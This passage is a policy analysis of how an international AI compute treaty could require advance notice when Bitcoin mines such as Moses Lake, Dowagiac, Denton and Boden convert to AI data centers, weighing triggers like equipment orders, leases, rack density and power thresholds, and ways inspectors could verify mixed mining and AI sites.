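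The end of mining is a poor trigger for notice, though it has the clearest date. It would have given 584 days' notice at Moses Lake, where Keel cleared the site before building, but as few as 91 at Dowagiac, where Hyperscale Data kept its miners running during the refit. If Hyperscale Data had kept to its June plan, some AI chips would have been running before mining ended. Mines also close because Bitcoin's price has fallen, so a closure alone doesn't show whether a site will be converted to AI computing.

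The start of construction is hard to date. The state record gives June 8, but Keel says it broke ground in the third quarter, which is between 23 and 114 days later. Both could be accurate, since one date may refer to clearing land and the other to pouring foundations. A company that wanted to delay its notice would choose the later definition. The treaty would do better to tie notice to a document, such as the first signed order for cooling or electrical equipment. At both sites that order probably came before every stage in the table, so requiring notice then would have given more warning than any of the table's figures.

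Requiring notice a fixed number of days before power-on, such as 180, would be awkward for operators. Hyperscale Data hoped to open in late September, so a 180-day rule would have required notice around the start of April, before it had a customer or had announced the equipment order. Its opening date then moved by more than two months, and an owner can't reliably calculate a deadline from a date that keeps changing.

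It would be easier to count forward from the first equipment order. The owner would give notice when signing the order and could not bring in AI chips for a set time afterwards. If Hyperscale Data had given notice as late as May 11, a 90-day wait would have ended on August 9, well before its most optimistic opening date. A 180-day wait would have ended on November 7, which would have prevented an opening on that date but not the one planned for December.

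New construction can be fast too. Giga Energy, a Texas developer, began building a 60 MW AI data center in Hunt County in July 2026, on a new site rather than a converted mine. It aims to finish in less than eight months (Bacudo 2026, *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease*), though that is the developer's own target. If Giga meets it, the build will take less than half the 543 days listed for Moses Lake, which has less than a third of the power. Having power already doesn't guarantee a faster build. A 90-day wait from the start of construction would have ended by the end of October, well before the planned opening in spring 2027.

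Three projects are too few to determine how long the wait should be, but they suggest that 90 days would burden an ordinary operator little or not at all. That is more than six times the notice in the MIRI draft. Requiring notice when the decision to build is made, as the IAEA's modified code does, would give even more warning, but a decision is harder to date than an order.

### What outsiders can see

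Governments won't always send the notices they owe, so it matters how much of the work others could detect. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW because of the outdoor cooling equipment. They say the chips in a data center of that size fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but cooling them usually takes tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which ordinary buildings that small rarely have. Towers are uneconomic below 5 to 10 MW, and at around 1 MW the owner can use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket. A container with 100 H100s needs only outdoor units like those of a commercial air conditioner, and 43 percent of American commercial buildings have packaged units of that general kind.

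Moses Lake would be easy to spot. At 18 MW it is above the threshold. The owner has torn down the old building and dug up the whole site, and satellite images would show this long before any cooling equipment appeared.

Dowagiac is also above the threshold, but it would be harder to recognize. The campus covers 617,000 square feet, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why GPUS Stock Is Rallying*, and the refit for the first 20 MW covers only about a tenth of that. Most of the work is indoors. The cooling plant should be visible, but it would look less unusual on a building that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a federal survey in which 43 percent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Dowagiac is about three times the survey's cutoff. New cooling plant would also stand out less at large factories, many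 of which already have cooling towers for their own processes. An inspector would probably learn more by comparing images from before and after the work than from one image of the finished site.

A cryptocurrency mine with liquid-cooled ASICs may already have the outdoor cooling equipment that AI chips would need, so there might be nothing new to photograph. Infrared images wouldn't help much, since the site gives off about the same total heat if its power use doesn't change. Drones and aircraft can see finer detail than satellites, but a government hiding a conversion could bar them from its airspace.

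Electricity records could show a drop in demand between the old use and the new one. At Dowagiac, 28 MW of mining stopped on September 1 and the first AI power is due no earlier than December, so demand there should stay far below its former level for at least three months. Moses Lake will be without its mining load for eight months or more. A utility would notice either drop, but it could not tell from the meter whether the owner was converting the mine, selling it or waiting for a better Bitcoin price. An owner who moved from mining to AI a few megawatts at a time, as Hyperscale Data first intended, would avoid such a drop.

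Public records are often more informative than images, at least in countries that publish them. Aterio, which sells data on data center projects, found a new Amazon campus near Reno, Nevada, through an air-pollution permit (*U.S. AI Data Center Development Reaccelerates in January*, 2026). The application covered nine buildings, each with 38 generators of 3.5 MW. Most mines have no generators, so an application to install them at a mine would be a good clue to a conversion. By Bajarin's rule, 20 MW of AI computing would need 24 to 40 MW of generation, or 7 to 12 generators of the size Amazon chose.

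Company announcements helped even more at these two sites. Keel and Hyperscale Data are publicly traded and want investors to know about their AI plans. In June, Hyperscale Data promised monthly reports on its spending and construction progress, along with a reserve account to pay for electrical distribution, cooling and networking. For companies like these, a treaty notice would reveal little that shareholders didn't already know. But a private company might publish nothing, and a state-owned smelter could convert a hall without applying for any permit that foreigners could read. Both sites are also in the United States, where records are unusually open.

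Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using permits, company documents and satellite images, identified facilities holding just 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites, so a wider search would find more, but smaller sites leave fewer records and employ fewer people who might reveal them.

### Choosing which works count

The treaty could require notice when an owner signs an order for cooling or power distribution designed to support more than 40 kW in any one rack. Air-cooled cryptocurrency mines and most ordinary factory repairs would stay well below this level, while a hall for current frontier AI racks would exceed it several times over. If the treaty required notice for any building work at a powered site, the treaty body would also receive reports about roofs and parking lots.

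The limit should apply to the densest rack in the design, because an average can hide a conversion. If 20 MW of AI racks were put in a corner of a very large building, the power density averaged over the whole floor could look low. A limit based on floor area would have the same problem, since the Dowagiac refit takes up only a tenth of the campus.

A limit on rack density would stay useful longer than one on computing speed, because AI racks are getting denser and new ones will exceed 40 kW by more each year. The main risk is that mining racks will also get denser and cause more false alarms. Bitdeer's cabinets of more than 50 kW suggest this has already begun. Raising the limit to 100 kW would remove most of those alarms, but it would also let an owner install AI racks of 50 to 100 kW without notice. The lower limit with an exemption for mining seems better, because inspectors can check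 whether a machine is mining much more easily than they can find a hall that nobody reported.

A works trigger also needs a minimum size, or every office that installs a dense server rack would have to give notice. The minimum could be the 1 MW threshold that Scher and Thiergart suggested for registering data centers, enough to power about 770 H100s. Below 1 MW, the treaty would have to rely on tracking the chips themselves. Chip tracking is also the only protection against air-cooled conversions and containers delivered by truck.

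## A new tenant or a new owner of the chips

An air-cooled conversion may need little building work, but it often needs a new contract. Many former miners lease the hall to a company that brings its own chips and may sell the computing to someone else. A treaty could require notice when a new tenant signs a lease or when the chips change hands, but either rule has to specify which company's arrival triggers notice.

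### Four parties at one site

A converted site can have a *landowner*, a host, a *chip owner* (usually the tenant) and a *customer* whose AI work runs on the chips. One company can fill all four roles, but at a former Bitcoin mine in Denton, Texas, four different parties do.

The city owns the land. It leases 78.85 acres to Core Scientific, a mining company that now mostly hosts AI, and has power contracts with it, according to the American Public Power Association. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, owns the processors that Core Scientific hosts there. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) estimates that these processors amount to 253,000 H100-equivalents and draw 262 MW. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI is the likely customer, and TheEnergyMag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that CoreWeave plans to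 lease the capacity to OpenAI.

Public records show only part of this. *Data Centers in Texas*, from the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts, lists sites registered for a tax exemption, with separate columns for owner, occupant and operator. For Denton, it lists a CoreWeave subsidiary as the occupant, Core Scientific and CoreWeave as the operators, and no owner. It has no column for a customer such as OpenAI, and a treaty register with the same three columns would also leave out customers.

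### Core Scientific and its tenants

Core Scientific's business depends on keeping these roles apart. According to its *Form 10-Q/A* for the third quarter of 2025, the company supplies space, power, cooling, security and facility operations. The tenant gets exclusive use of its space, pays the actual cost of its power each month, and pays for some of the construction. Core Scientific received about $329 million from its AI hosting customer in the first nine months of 2025, mostly or entirely for work on the sites.

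In July 2026, Core Scientific (2026) announced agreements with the chipmaker AMD for about 530 megawatts at five sites, which brought its total leased capacity to about 1.1 gigawatts. MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* lists the AMD deal by site, and MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* gives the CoreWeave total.

| Tenant | Sites | Leased capacity | Delivery |
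|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Five campuses, including Denton, Texas, and Dalton, Georgia | 590 MW | 485 MW by September 30, 2026; the rest by early 2027 |
| AMD | Pecos and Hunt, Texas; Muskogee, Oklahoma | About 380 MW | Pecos first, in the first half of 2027; AMD projects complete in 2028 |
| An unnamed company that rents out AI computing | Auburn, Alabama; Dalton, Georgia | About 150 MW | 2027 to 2028 |

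AMD has guaranteed the unnamed company's payments for 15 years. That company's space could power about 115,000 H100s at 1.3 kW each, and the public doesn't know who will run the chips there. Dalton will have two AI tenants, so "the tenant" of a site can mean more than one company.

The type of lease affects how much the host knows. AMD's own leases are *triple-net*, which generally means that the tenant pays nearly all the running costs, including power and maintenance, so the host may have little reason to learn what happens inside the hall. The unnamed company has *modified gross* leases, under which the host pays some of those costs.

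### A new tenant as the trigger

The simplest version of the rule would require notice whenever a new company leases space at a powered site. It would work well at Cedarvale, near Pyote in West Texas. Until March 15, 2026, the Texas Comptroller listed subsidiaries of Ionic Digital, a mining company, as the site's owner, occupant and operator. A new registration took effect the next day, listing a subsidiary of Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing, as the occupant. Ionic remained the owner and one of two operators, so an inspector who checked only the site's owner would have seen no change. In January, Amazon had similarly replaced the mining company Cipher as occupant of Cipher's Black Pearl site.

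A lease can also give early warning. The Denton registration took effect on September 19, 2024, 43 days before construction began and 254 days before the first 8 MW of AI computing. These lead times may be off, because the Comptroller seems to replace names without changing dates. The entry for Helios, another former mine in Texas, lists CoreWeave as the occupant under a registration from June 2021, years before CoreWeave leased the site. A treaty register should record the date of each change of party.

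The date of a lease also stays the same when construction runs late, as it did at Denton. Rain and wind delayed the work there by about 60 days, according to TheEnergyMag.

However, the lease isn't always the first sign of a conversion. Core Scientific began developing several of the AMD sites before signing contracts for them, and the building shell for the first 185 MW at Pecos was nearly complete when the company discussed the deal in late July. Requiring notice when cooling or electrical equipment is ordered would have led to earlier notice there, as it would at Keel's Moses Lake site, which still has no tenant. The treaty should probably require notice at the equipment order or the lease, whichever comes first.

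The rule misses a miner that buys AI chips and runs them in its own hall, because there is no new tenant. IREN, a Bitcoin miner that also rents out its own GPUs, has registered one subsidiary as the owner and operator of its Horizon data center in Texas and another as the occupant. Read literally, the rule would require notice of a lease between the two, but not of an identical conversion by a company with no subsidiaries. The treaty should treat companies under common control as one party and rely on the arrival of AI chips, or on building work, to reveal conversions like IREN's.

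A rule that covers only new tenants would also miss growth by an existing tenant. At Denton, CoreWeave grew from 8 MW in May 2025 to 262 MW in July 2026. AMD has exclusive rights to reserve about 1.9 gigawatts more, which Core Scientific expects to provide at Pecos, Hunt and Muskogee, where AMD is already a tenant. That would be enough power for about 1.5 million H100s, and none of it would require notice. The first notice should therefore state the most power the tenant can draw under its lease, and any later agreement or option that raises this maximum should require another notice.

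There would also be false alarms. If one AI company took over another's lease and chips, the owner would have to give notice even though the hall, the hardware and the work might all stay the same. Treating cloud customers as tenants would cause many more false alarms, because a company that rents out GPUs by the hour may gain and lose customers every day.

### Three narrower versions

The first alternative is to require notice only when a site takes its first tenant whose business is AI. This avoids a false alarm when one AI tenant replaces another, but it misses later AI tenants that add capacity. AMD leased space at Riot's Rockdale campus in January 2026 and received its first 25 MW in the second quarter. Riot then leased 191 MW there to a second tenant for 20 years, according to TheEnergyMag's *Riot Platforms Details Q2 2026 Results* (2026). Only AMD's lease would have required notice,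 although the second lease provides enough power for about 147,000 H100s.

A new tenant's line of business is also a poor test. Amazon is a retailer and a general cloud company, and AMD designs chips, but either could install AI chips at the site. A simpler approach would be for the host to obtain a written statement from every new tenant about whether it plans to install AI chips. A tenant that said no and installed them anyway would be in breach, and the statement would cover air-cooled halls that a limit on rack density would miss.

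A second version would require notice when control of more than a threshold amount of installed chips passes to another party. This would cover a sale even if the chips stayed in place. The threshold could be about 1,000 H100-equivalents, close to the level at which Aguirre's proposal would require a license. Legal ownership would be a bad measure of control, since companies often hold chips in subsidiaries set up to borrow money. The occupant at Cedarvale, for example, is called Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV. Refinancing such a company could change the legal owner without changing who uses the chips.

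Control could instead mean having the right, for more than 90 days, to decide what runs on the chips. Ninety days is the longest gap between register updates in the MIRI draft. Under this definition, OpenAI would control the Denton chips if it had exclusive use of them for years, even though CoreWeave owned them. Someone renting a few servers for a week would not control them.

The last version would require notice only when control passes to a party in another country. The November export restrictions on chips bound for Singapore and Malaysia suggest that governments already care about this. But officials would have to look at the parent company. Nscale's subsidiary at Cedarvale, for example, has an American legal form. The rule would also miss every conversion by a domestic company, and these are probably most of the conversions in the United States.

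The table applies all four rules to five events. The last two are invented.

| Event | Any new tenant | First AI tenant | Control of 1,000 H100-equivalents | Control passes abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale replaces Ionic at Cedarvale | Notice | Notice | None until chips are installed | Notice, if officials look at the parent |
| Riot's second AI tenant arrives at Rockdale | Notice | None | None until chips are installed | Depends on the tenant |
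| A miner installs its own AI chips | None | None | None | None |
| A domestic buyer takes over 5,000 installed H100s and the lease | Notice | None | Notice | None |
| A foreign customer rents 50 chips for a week | None | None | None | Notice, unless the rule has a minimum size and period |

Apart from the miner's own purchase, only the first two events turn a site into an AI site or add an AI hall to it. A lease should therefore require advance notice whenever a tenant takes or adds space for AI chips, above the same 1 MW minimum as for building work. A domestic change of control is less urgent, because the chips are already on the register and inspectors can learn of the change from the next update. A transfer of control abroad should require advance notice, because a different government then becomes responsible for the company that decides what the chips do. That notice should use the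 same 1,000-chip threshold and 90-day period.

### Who should owe the notice

The state where the site is located would notify the treaty body. That state's law would have to specify which company must inform the government beforehand.

The host is the obvious choice to give notice because it stays at the site when tenants change. It has signed the lease and knows how much power it has promised and when the hall will be ready. But Core Scientific, as host, can't reliably report which chips CoreWeave will install, and neither Core Scientific nor the city would necessarily know that OpenAI is involved. The chip owner has that information, but it may be a new subsidiary with no staff in the country.

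*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers, the companies that supply computing to AI developers, keep records of who their large customers are and how much computing each one uses. Providers would usually hold these records and hand them over when the law required, though regulators might demand immediate reports of very large training runs. Heim and colleagues consider the record keeping highly feasible because providers already collect much of the data for billing. The proposal also covers companies that use their own computing internally, so a miner that bought its own AI chips would have to keep records too.

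The proposal fits CoreWeave better than Core Scientific. It describes providers as companies that own and operate data centers and can see how customers use the hardware, but at Denton the two companies split that role. Core Scientific can measure the power, and CoreWeave can see who is using the chips.

The host and the chip owner should therefore both report. The host would give the tenant's name, the location, the maximum power and the date the hall will be ready. The chip owner would report the type and number of chips and keep customer records that the government could request. Because a tenant might fail to file, the law could forbid the host to hand over the hall until the host has seen the tenant's report. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which providers would withhold computing from a developer until it showed that it had notified the government.

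Inspectors could compare the two reports. Epoch AI's figures for Denton work out to about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. If CoreWeave declared only 100,000 H100-equivalents of the same chips there, inspectors could ask what was using the other 160 MW. This would do little against a government that wanted to hide a site, because officials could make the reports agree.

### Commercial confidentiality

Companies will object that these notices reveal their plans. Riot describes its second tenant at Rockdale only as a "leading frontier AI lab", although the lease is worth about $9.1 billion. Core Scientific has not named the company at Auburn and Dalton or its customers. A competitor who knew the tenant's name, the megawatts and the delivery date could estimate how much computing a lab would have a year or two later. Landowners and suppliers might also raise their prices.

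The usual reply is that the notice would go to the treaty body and would not be published. The IAEA works this way, and its model agreement requires it to protect the commercial and industrial secrets that inspectors learn. Some of the information is public anyway. The Texas list shows Anthropic as the occupant of three sites, including one that Cipher owns, so at least some AI companies accept publication in return for a tax exemption. Others might not, and some occupants on the list are companies whose names reveal very little, such as Paile LLC, which appears at five or more sites.

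Even if notices are unpublished, a leak could tell rival governments where a particular lab was about to expand, since their citizens would probably work for the treaty body. The register would already contain the location and number of the chips, so a notice would add only the tenant's name and several months' warning. That limits the risk.

The treaty could reduce the risk further by requiring the notice to name only the host and the chip owner, whom inspectors need to contact to arrange a visit. The government would withhold the customer's name and give the treaty body a code instead, using the same code at every site. Inspectors could then see that one customer was collecting chips at several sites without knowing who it was. This would help them detect developers who split their work among providers to avoid the rules, as Heim and colleagues warn some might. If the total under one code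 passed a treaty limit, the government would have to disclose the name. The system would be harder to run for a customer with chips in several countries, because their governments would have to agree on the code.

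## Sites that run mining and AI together

A host that leases one hall to an AI company can keep mining in the others. Many miners that move into AI run both businesses for months, and a few may do so for years. Such a site is hard to cover with a notice rule because it can shift from one use to the other without changing much on any single day.

### How the power moves

At a mixed site, one grid connection feeds a substation, and separate cables called *feeders* run from there to each hall or row of containers. The utility limits how much power the whole site can draw. Owners often pay for that capacity whether they use it or not, so it makes sense to keep miners running until an AI hall is ready to use their share of the power. The owner clears the miners out of one hall, refits it, installs AI chips and starts billing customers while the other halls go on mining. The utility's meter records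 only the site's total power use, not each hall's.

IREN, which mines Bitcoin and rents out its own GPUs, has been adding AI computing at several sites at once. In February, it wrote off $31.8 million of mining machines because it was replacing ASICs with GPUs across its sites in British Columbia (IREN, 2026). In May, IREN (2026) attributed a fall in its revenue partly to removing mining machines before their replacement GPUs were installed and earning revenue. According to IREN (2026), by late August it had handed Microsoft the first of four 50 MW liquid-cooled AI deployments at Childress, Texas, was commissioning the second, and expected to deliver the other two before the end of the year.

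The miners kept running throughout. "We continue to operate Bitcoin miners at certain of our data centers," IREN wrote in its latest quarterly filing, as The Block's *IREN's bitcoin mining revenue drops 58% as firm plans full exit* (2026) reports. IREN aims to finish most of the move by December 31, 2026, and expects a small amount of mining to continue through 2027. Its average hash rate fell from 45.3 exahashes a second in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.8 a year later, a drop of 81 percent. (An exahash is a billion billion hashes.)

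That drop gives a rough idea of how much power IREN stopped using for mining. If a mining machine computes 200 trillion hashes a second and draws 3 to 5 kW, IREN switched off the equivalent of about 180,000 machines, which would have used between 550 and 910 MW. The range is wide because some machines draw more power than others. IREN also may not yet have the AI chips to use all of that power. The hash rate covers the whole company, so it doesn't show which sites have changed, and a treaty would need the same figures for each site.

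IREN's contract with Nvidia matters more for the choice of trigger, because a threshold of 40 kW per rack for new cooling and wiring might never apply to the halls it covers. Under this five-year, $3.4 billion deal, IREN will install air-cooled Blackwell GPUs in 60 MW of existing data centers at Childress, starting in early 2027. That much power could run about 46,000 H100s. The gap for air-cooled conversions would therefore include large companies with current chips as well as small operators with old ones.

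### Boden, Sweden

HIVE, a Canadian company that once mined Ethereum on GPUs, announced a smaller plan in October 2025 for Boden, a town in northern Sweden where it was mining Bitcoin. It would convert a data center there into a liquid-cooled AI facility for 2,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to w.media's *HIVE Digital upgrades AI Cloud infrastructure in Sweden* (2025). It isn't certain that HIVE meant its main site in the town, the 32 MW Big Boden, but the calculation below assumes a site of that size.

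At 1.3 kW each, 2,000 chips would use 2.6 MW, or about 8 percent of the site's power. Their computing power would be at least 125 times the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents if each was at least as fast as an H100, and about 310 times if they were Blackwell GPUs. The 8 percent is approximate because 1.3 kW is a rate for H100 servers, and Nvidia's 130 kW rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs works out to about 1.8 kW per chip. BTC-Echo's *Sorgen um Bitcoin-Sicherheit* reports that a new HIVE site in British Columbia will start with 5 MW and have room for about 2,000 GPUs, or 2.5 kW each, though HIVE may have left itself spare capacity.

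| Power per chip | Basis | 2,000 chips at 32 MW | 10,000 chips at 32 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 kW | H100 servers | 2.6 MW (8%) | 13 MW (41%) |
| 1.8 kW | Nvidia's 72-GPU rack | 3.6 MW (11%) | 18 MW (56%) |
| 2.5 kW | HIVE's British Columbia site | 5 MW (16%) | 25 MW (78%) |

The last column reflects how the plan has grown. In March 2026, HIVE was winding down its Boden mining in stages after a dispute with the Swedish tax authorities, and it was considering whether to stop mining in Sweden. Evertiq's *HIVE köper datacenter i Boden* (2026) reports that HIVE then bought Big Boden from the town's development company while shutting down mining there. Basis Desk's *HIVE Eyes $45M Annual Revenue from Sweden AI Data Center* (2026) reports that in November HIVE was negotiating a ten-year deal to host 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs there for about $45 million a year. Basis Desk labels its article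 as AI-generated, so the details need confirming.

If the report is right, the plan grew from about a tenth of the site's power to most of it within thirteen months. Whether the larger plan passes 50 percent depends on which rate an official uses for the chips.

### A percentage as the trigger

The share of power used for AI seems a natural measure of how far a mixed site has converted from mining. ERCOT uses a similar measure, classing a large site as a computing load when computing accounts for half its demand. But ERCOT wanted to identify sites that might drop off the grid together (Gravois 2026, *Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements*), while a treaty would need to identify sites that have converted to AI.

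The table shows how many H100s a site could run before reaching each of two possible limits. The last column gives 1 MW as a share of the site's power.

| Site | H100s at 5 percent | H100s at 50 percent | 1 MW as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Boden, 32 MW | 1,200 | 12,300 | 3.1% |
| 75 MW site | 2,900 | 28,800 | 1.3% |
| Average mine in EIA's count, 102 MW | 3,900 | 39,200 | 1.0% |
| 500 MW mine | 19,200 | 192,000 | 0.2% |

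If the limit were 50 percent of a site's power, the owner of a 75 MW site could run nearly 29,000 H100s without giving notice. Lowering the limit to 5 percent would help at that site, but the owner of a 500 MW mine could still run about 19,000, more than Keel's entire new data center at Moses Lake would hold. The limit would have to be about 0.2 percent to require notice for the first megawatt of AI computing at the largest mines, and it would then also require notice for four AI chips at a 2 MW site.

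The treaty would also have to specify whether AI's share is measured by capacity, by energy used over time, or by power use at a given moment. Suppose that a 100 MW site has 4 MW of AI chips and 96 MW of miners. AI has 4 percent of the capacity. If the AI chips run constantly and the miners run only 60 percent of the time because electricity is sometimes too expensive, AI uses about 6.5 percent of the energy. On a hot afternoon when every miner is off, AI uses all the power. Under a 5 percent limit, the site would be below the limit by the first measure and above it by the other two, with no change in its hardware.

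Contracted capacity is the steadiest of the three, but the owner can change it. Six megawatts of AI is 6 percent of a 100 MW connection but 4.6 percent of a 130 MW one, so an operator near the limit could avoid it by asking the utility for more power and using the extra to run old mining machines.

### Mixtures under the chemical weapons treaty

The best-known treaty rule based on proportions comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules, and members must declare plants that handle more than a set amount of the ones with industrial uses. A plant that blends a small quantity of such a chemical into a large vat of something harmless poses little danger, so the negotiators exempted mixtures with a low concentration, unless the chemical's total weight and the ease of recovering it created a risk. They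 didn't say how low the concentration had to be.

The members set the limits later. In 2000 they exempted mixtures containing 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, and applied the same limit to the less dangerous part of Schedule 2. They did not set limits for the rest of Schedule 2 until 2009. It consists of a nerve agent once sold as a pesticide (amiton), an incapacitating agent (BZ), and a toxic gas that is a by-product of making plastics like Teflon (PFIB). In the meantime governments applied their own limits, so one might declare a plant that another would leave out.

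The 2009 rule exempts mixtures containing 1 percent or less of the chemical, whatever the quantity. Mixtures between 1 and 10 percent are exempt only if the plant's yearly amount stays below the level at which it becomes liable to inspection, which is 10 kilograms for BZ and 1 tonne for the other two chemicals.

A threshold based on share makes sense for chemicals because someone who wanted the PFIB in a diluted waste stream would need equipment and time to separate it. An AI server computes as fast in a 500 MW mine as in a 5 MW one, and its owner can use it without removing any ASICs. The reason for exempting weak mixtures therefore doesn't apply to mixed sites, and only the limit on the total amount carries over.

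Scher and Thiergart also use the number of AI chips, rather than AI's share of a site, when they consider exempting data centers with few such chips from monitoring. They are wary even of that exemption because training could be split among small sites.

### Absolute limits, halls and steps

A fixed limit for the whole site avoids most of these problems. The earlier 1 MW minimum for building work and leases would work here too. But chips are becoming more efficient, and 1 MW can power about 1,400 H100-equivalents in current Nvidia racks, compared with 770 in H100 servers. Notice could therefore be due at 1 MW or 1,000 H100-equivalents, whichever comes first. The second limit is the same as the one suggested for a change of control.

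Owners of large mines may object to filing a notice for a 1 MW pilot project that uses 0.2 percent of their power, but the burden is small because they would file only once. Early notice is also more important from a large mine than from a small one, because a large mine has much more power available for chips that might be added later.

The limit that triggers notice should apply to the total power of a site's AI chips, not to each hall. With a limit of 1 MW per hall, the owner of a campus with twenty halls could put 0.9 MW of AI chips in each and run about 14,000 H100s without notice. Owners could also stay under the limit by adding partitions or using more containers. The notice should still say which halls will hold the chips, because companies convert mines hall by hall and inspectors need to know where to look.

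If a treaty required only one notice, at 1 MW, later growth like CoreWeave's at Denton would be reported only in the register. The treaty could also require a notice each time the site's AI power doubled, at 2 MW, 4 MW, 8 MW and so on. An owner who converted all of a 500 MW mine would then send nine notices, and the owners of most small sites would send two or three.

The top steps are too wide, because after the notice at 256 MW the owner could add another 244 MW, enough for about 188,000 H100s, before having to give notice again. Requiring notice at each doubling or each additional 50 MW, whichever came first, would close most of that gap and raise the total from nine notices to fifteen. IREN's deployments at Childress are 50 MW each, so a large company would file about once per building. An owner who already knew the schedule could cover several steps in one notice by giving a date for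 each.

The steps should be measured in power rather than H100-equivalents, so that routine chip replacement doesn't require a new notice. A rise in AI power at a mixed site usually means that more of the site has stopped mining. The levels should also be fixed in advance, because if the treaty measured growth over the previous year, an owner could expand by 90 percent a year indefinitely and never send a second notice.

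The table applies each rule to four changes. The last two are invented.

| Change | 5 percent of site power | 1 MW per site | 1 MW per hall | Steps from 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chips in one hall at a 32 MW mine | Notice | Notice | Notice | Notice |
| Growth there to 10,000 chips | None | None | Only if another hall passes 1 MW | Notice |
| 18,000 H100s in one hall of a 500 MW mine | None | Notice | Notice | Notice |
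| 0.9 MW of AI chips in each of twenty halls at the same mine | None | Notice | None | Notice |

### Checking a declared split

All of these rules depend on the owner's figure for AI power. Several kinds of evidence could be used to check that figure, but nobody seems to have tried this at a mixed site, and most of what follows is inferred from how mines and AI halls work.

The simplest option is a separate meter for each hall, which lets inspectors read the AI halls directly and check that all the readings add up to the total at the grid connection. Small discrepancies matter in that check because transformers and cables at a 100 MW site might lose 2 percent of the power, or 2 MW, which is as much as 1,500 H100s would use. A meter on a 10 MW AI hall that is accurate to half a percent leaves a margin of only about 40 H100s, but it can't detect AI chips hidden in a hall that the owner has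 declared as a mine.

Inspectors would have to look in the mining halls too. Cameras there would show whether AI chips arrive, unlike the cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose for checking that declared chips don't leave. Inspectors could also open a random sample of machines to look for AI servers disguised as mining machines. A 30 MW hall might hold 10,000 machines. A sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of 100 disguised servers, but only a 9 percent chance of including one of three. Three eight-chip servers are enough to exceed the MIRI threshold, and inspectors would have to open about 6,300 machines for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

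An inspector could use mining output as an independent check on how much power goes to mining. Miners receive about 450 new bitcoins a day in total, roughly in proportion to their hash rates, so the inspector could estimate hash rate from coins mined, and then power from hash rate. IREN's output fell by 80 percent, from 2,039 coins in the third quarter of 2025 to 402 a year later, almost exactly in line with its reported hash rate.

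Suppose the owner of a 100 MW site declares 10 MW of AI and 90 MW of mining, with mining machines that each compute 200 trillion hashes a second and draw 3.5 kW. The miners should produce about 5.1 exahashes a second. If the coins they earned implied only 4 exahashes a second, they would be using about 70 MW, leaving 20 MW unexplained, enough for about 15,000 H100s. The comparison has to use coins earned and energy used over the same period, because miners often switch off. It is also coarse, since a 5 percent error in the machines' efficiency would hide 4.5 MW, enough for about 3,500 H100s.

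An owner could cheat by buying hash rate from another mine and claiming it as the site's own. To prevent this, an inspector could bring fresh data for the hall to hash while watching its outside connections. Results with a given number of leading zeros turn up at random but at a known average rate per hash, so counting them over a set time measures the hash rate. Ten thousand such results would measure it to within about 1 percent.

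### What a fast power meter can add

A meter may also help show what the AI chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that relies on the regular power swings of large training runs. About once a second, the chips compute together at high power, then pause to exchange results at lower power. The site's demand rises and falls with them, though the rate drifts as chips overheat or a slow machine holds up the rest. The method therefore borrows a technique from sonar that searches for the most plausible path of a slowly drifting frequency.

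On simulated data, the detection method identified at least 96 percent of training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Ordinary utility meters, which typically report about every 15 minutes, are too slow for this.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways for an operator to hide a run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle helped much. The most effective version hid up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of observation still caught 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments on a real chip, that version also required 93 percent more computing to train the model equally well.

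These results are encouraging but don't yet apply to a mine. The tests used no measurements from a working data center, and the authors themselves chose much of the model for chips that answer users' questions. A training run mixed with other work was still detectable at a fifth of the site's AI load, but the other work was also AI. The 2,000 chips at Boden would have been only about 8 percent of the load, alongside mining machines whose fans and power supplies the study didn't simulate. A battery between the chips and the meter could also smooth the rhythm away, and some owners may install one just to satisfy the grid operator.

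The method also produces false alarms because it detects any regular cycle, whatever the cause. In simulations, it misclassified five loads that weren't training, including a repetitive non-AI program and a power controller, as training at least 97 percent of the time. A meter also can't establish how much computing a site has done. Kimpson and colleagues write that total energy only weakly bounds the amount of computing when an operator is trying to deceive the verifier. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect that classifying chips' work from their power use would be difficult against a determined government.

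Most of these weaknesses shrink if the fast meter sits on the AI hall's own feeder instead of the grid connection. The AI chips are the only load there, so the miners can't blur the signal. A second fast meter on the mining feeder might also help. Mining machines work independently, so a steady once-a-second rhythm in the power draw of a hall that should contain only miners would be a good reason to visit. This second meter wouldn't reveal hidden chips that were only answering users' questions.

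### Banning mixed sites or metering them

The simplest answer would be to forbid AI chips at any site that still mines. This would go further than the MIRI draft, which aims to keep AI chips apart from other computers. Inspectors would then have one kind of machine to check behind each grid connection, and a single AI server in a mine would be a breach. The ban might cost owners little where mining is already ending. Hyperscale Data and HIVE chose to stop mining before their AI halls opened, and IREN's mining brought in $28 million in the quarter to September, against about $200 million from AI.

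A year earlier, IREN's mining had earned $233 million in a quarter. Under a ban, IREN would have had to switch off every miner at Childress to add its first AI hall there. An owner in that position would either put off the AI hall or be tempted not to declare it, so the ban would cost the most just when an honest notice matters most. A company with several sites could convert them one at a time, but the owner of a single mine could not. Riot is mining more Bitcoin than a year ago while also leasing space to AI tenants.

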